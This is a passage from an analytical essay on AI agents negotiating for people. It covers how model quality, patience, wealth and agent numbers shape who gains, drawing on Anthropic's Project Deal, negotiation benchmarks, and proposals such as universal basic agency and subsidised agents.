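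Krier's charge on claimed prices would also take a larger share of poor people's spare money. At 5 percent, the household would pay $10 a month to honestly claim $200. That is 15 percent of its spare money but only 0.5 percent of the neighbour's.

Krier calls the choice of starting rights constitutional, and would begin with the rights courts have already established and leave changes to democratic politics. This seems right, but it means that much of who gets what is decided before any agent starts to bargain.

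### Two models in the same market

Coase also noticed that when several payments would suit both sides, the amount paid depends on how shrewdly they bargain. When people delegate the bargaining to AI agents, it depends on how shrewdly those agents bargain.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports a December 2025 experiment in which AI agents traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Each employee told a Claude model what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their agents then traded on the company's messaging platform without consulting them. Each employee had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold.

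Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only one all-Opus market counted, and the participants did not know which one until the end. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

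Anthropic compared sales of the same item across markets and estimated that an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. The estimated price differences could be somewhat too high because the agents chose which deals to pursue, and Opus may have found better opportunities as well as bargaining better.

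The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave an average of 4.05 to deals by Opus and 4.06 to deals by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily arise by chance, but the sample is too small to rule out that some of them sensed a difference. People would struggle to notice from a single deal that they had overpaid by $2.45, since they never see the price a better agent would have got.

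*Project Deal* is good evidence that the quality of an agent's model affects the results it gets, but it cannot show the effect of unequal wealth, because everyone had the same budget and chance decided who got the better model. The participants were also volunteers from one company trading cheap items with colleagues, and one of them asked Claude not to haggle because it was important to seem nice.

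### Weak sellers and impatient buyers

An earlier simulation showed a similar pattern at higher prices. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over electronics, vehicles and property. Compared with a negotiation between two strong agents, buyers with weak agents paid 1 to 2 percent more, or $300 to $600 on a $30,000 car, while sellers with weak agents received 7 to 14 percent less. Larger versions of the same model also got better deals in both roles.

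Zhu and colleagues also varied the buyer's budget, and found that a larger budget could hurt the user. Agents with generous budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, and some revealed the budget and then paid more than the list price. The average discount varied by almost 9 percentage points across budgets, partly because a buyer who cannot afford the list price can only complete a purchase at a discount. Poorer users faced a different risk, because weak agents sometimes agreed to prices above the user's limit, mostly when that limit was low. The worst model did this in about 12 percent of cases.

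The models in that study are now old, but later ones still differ. *E-Commerce Bench* (August 2026) has models run a simulated business for a year and bargain with suppliers. It scores them by the share of each bargaining range they keep, and accepting the supplier's first quote scores 0.50. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.81 and Kimi K2.6 scored 0.60. If the range were worth $100, Claude Opus 4.7 would keep about $21 more than Kimi K2.6.

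However, the more capable model does not always win. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a supplier, using models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one got a better deal, as in *Project Deal*. When GPT-5-mini was the seller, a GPT-5-mini buyer got 42 percent of the profit from the deal, and a GPT-5.2 buyer got 52 percent. This pattern did not hold between companies. Alibaba's most capable model kept only 27 percent when it sold to the other companies' best models, so users cannot rely on general capability rankings to choose a negotiator. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19 percent of negotiations, while the strongest never did when they bargained with copies of themselves.

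Patience had the biggest influence on the split. Liang and Xu set it by telling both agents how much value each side would lose with every extra round. Buyers got about 67 percent of the profit when they were more patient than the seller and 26 percent when they were less patient. The experiment did not involve wealth, but people short of money often cannot wait. A tenant who has to move out by Friday will probably get a worse lease than one with savings, even if their agents are identical. An agent could pretend its user has more time, but if the landlord held out anyway, the tenant would be left without a home.

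The user's own skill may matter too. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), by Imas, Lee and Misra, people wrote instructions for agents that negotiated for them. The results varied at least as much as when people bargained in person, and they depended partly on what the researchers call "machine fluency", the ability to tell an agent what one wants. In *Project Deal*, by contrast, instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices. An interviewer drew out people's wishes there, which might have helped the less fluent, although nobody has tested that explanation.

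### Better agents and more of them

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, sort these differences by whether a person can get and use an agent at all, how good the agent is, and how many the person can run. They think this inequality differs from earlier gaps in access to technology because agents act for people and compete with one another directly. For example, one person's better negotiating agent can leave the other side with less.

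Wealthier people could end up with better agents because they spend more and so have more to gain from a stronger model. In *Project Deal*, the stronger model's advantage as a buyer was about 12 percent of the average price. If the same percentage held at all prices, someone who spent $2,000 a month through an agent would save about $240 by using the stronger model, and someone who spent $200 would save $24. If the stronger model cost $30 a month more, only the bigger spender would save enough to justify buying it.

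The benefit of running more agents depends on what they are doing. Suppose sellers' prices range evenly from $100 to $200. A person whose agents collect one quote will pay $150 on average, one with four quotes will pay $120, and one with nineteen will pay $105. The first few quotes make most of the difference, so a basic service would be nearly as good as an expensive one. Now suppose the agents are watching for a cancelled clinic appointment. If person A runs nine agents and person B runs one, all equally fast, A will get the appointment nine times out of ten, even if B's agent works perfectly.

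Sharp and colleagues do not think wider inequality is inevitable. They discuss universal basic agency, a proposal under which everyone would be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, even if some people had better ones. That would work well for collecting quotes. For the cancelled appointment, the clinic would also need to limit each patient to one request, or stop giving the slot to whoever asks first.

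### A negotiator for people who never had one

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that AI agents could give ordinary users help that mainly wealthy people now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. An agent could challenge an unfair charge or cancel a forgotten subscription. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* adds that agents could do tasks many people skip because they take too much effort, such as comparing insurance policies or negotiating a lease.

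Suppose a professional negotiator charges $500 and could save a poor tenant $400 a year and a rich tenant $2,000. Only the rich tenant would hire one. If an AI agent costs $10 and is half as good, it saves the poor tenant $200, for a net gain of $190. The rich tenant may still do better, but the poor tenant now has a passable negotiator instead of none.

This argument is strong where people already have to bargain, or where a firm sets the terms because customers lack the time to object. It is weaker where shops charge everyone the same posted price, which protects people who are bad at haggling. If agents made haggling easy enough to replace posted prices, differences in bargaining skill would matter where they now have no effect. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to reduce the effort and expense of searching and making contracts, but also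 to cause congestion and make prices harder to compare. They regard the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

Cheap agents also need permission to operate. Pattison and colleagues point out that many online platforms forbid or block them, often treating a user's own agent like a malicious bot. They want a strong presumption that people may use an agent wherever they could act themselves. They accept that stronger agents may exploit weaker ones, and mention certifying agents so that each deals only with others of similar ability. That might work when one person sells used furniture to another, but a tenant cannot choose the landlord's agent.

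### A better agent with the same purse

Subsidised agents address unequal bargaining skill, but people still have unequal amounts to spend. For example, suppose the noisy neighbour starts with the right to make noise, and the household gets a better agent, another $75 a month, or both. A weak agent gives away nine-tenths of the range between the least the neighbour would accept and the most the household would pay, and a strong agent one-tenth.

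| Household's spare money and agent | If the neighbour would stop for $30 | If the neighbour would stop for $100 |
|---|---|---|
| $67, weak agent | Pays $48 | No deal |
| $67, strong agent | Pays $32 | No deal |
| $142, weak agent | Pays $99 | Pays $106 |
| $142, strong agent | Pays $38 | Pays $101 |

When a deal is possible without extra money, the better agent saves the household $16. When the neighbour wants $100, no agent can help, because the household would pay at most $50. Giving the household an extra $75 raises that limit to about $106, which is enough to buy quiet. But if the household has a weak agent and the neighbour would have stopped for $30, about two-thirds of the $75 goes to the neighbour. People with little money and weak agents therefore need help with both.

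Krier also considers giving everyone a basic allocation of computing credits to spend as they like. If the credits buy only computing, they work like a voucher for a better agent. If the neighbour would accept them as payment, they work more like money, or like the virtual currency that Tomašev and colleagues propose giving out in equal amounts.

A town council could solve the household's problem more cheaply by giving it the right to quiet at night. The household would then not need an extra $75, and a simple agent would be enough as long as it could turn down any offer below $200.
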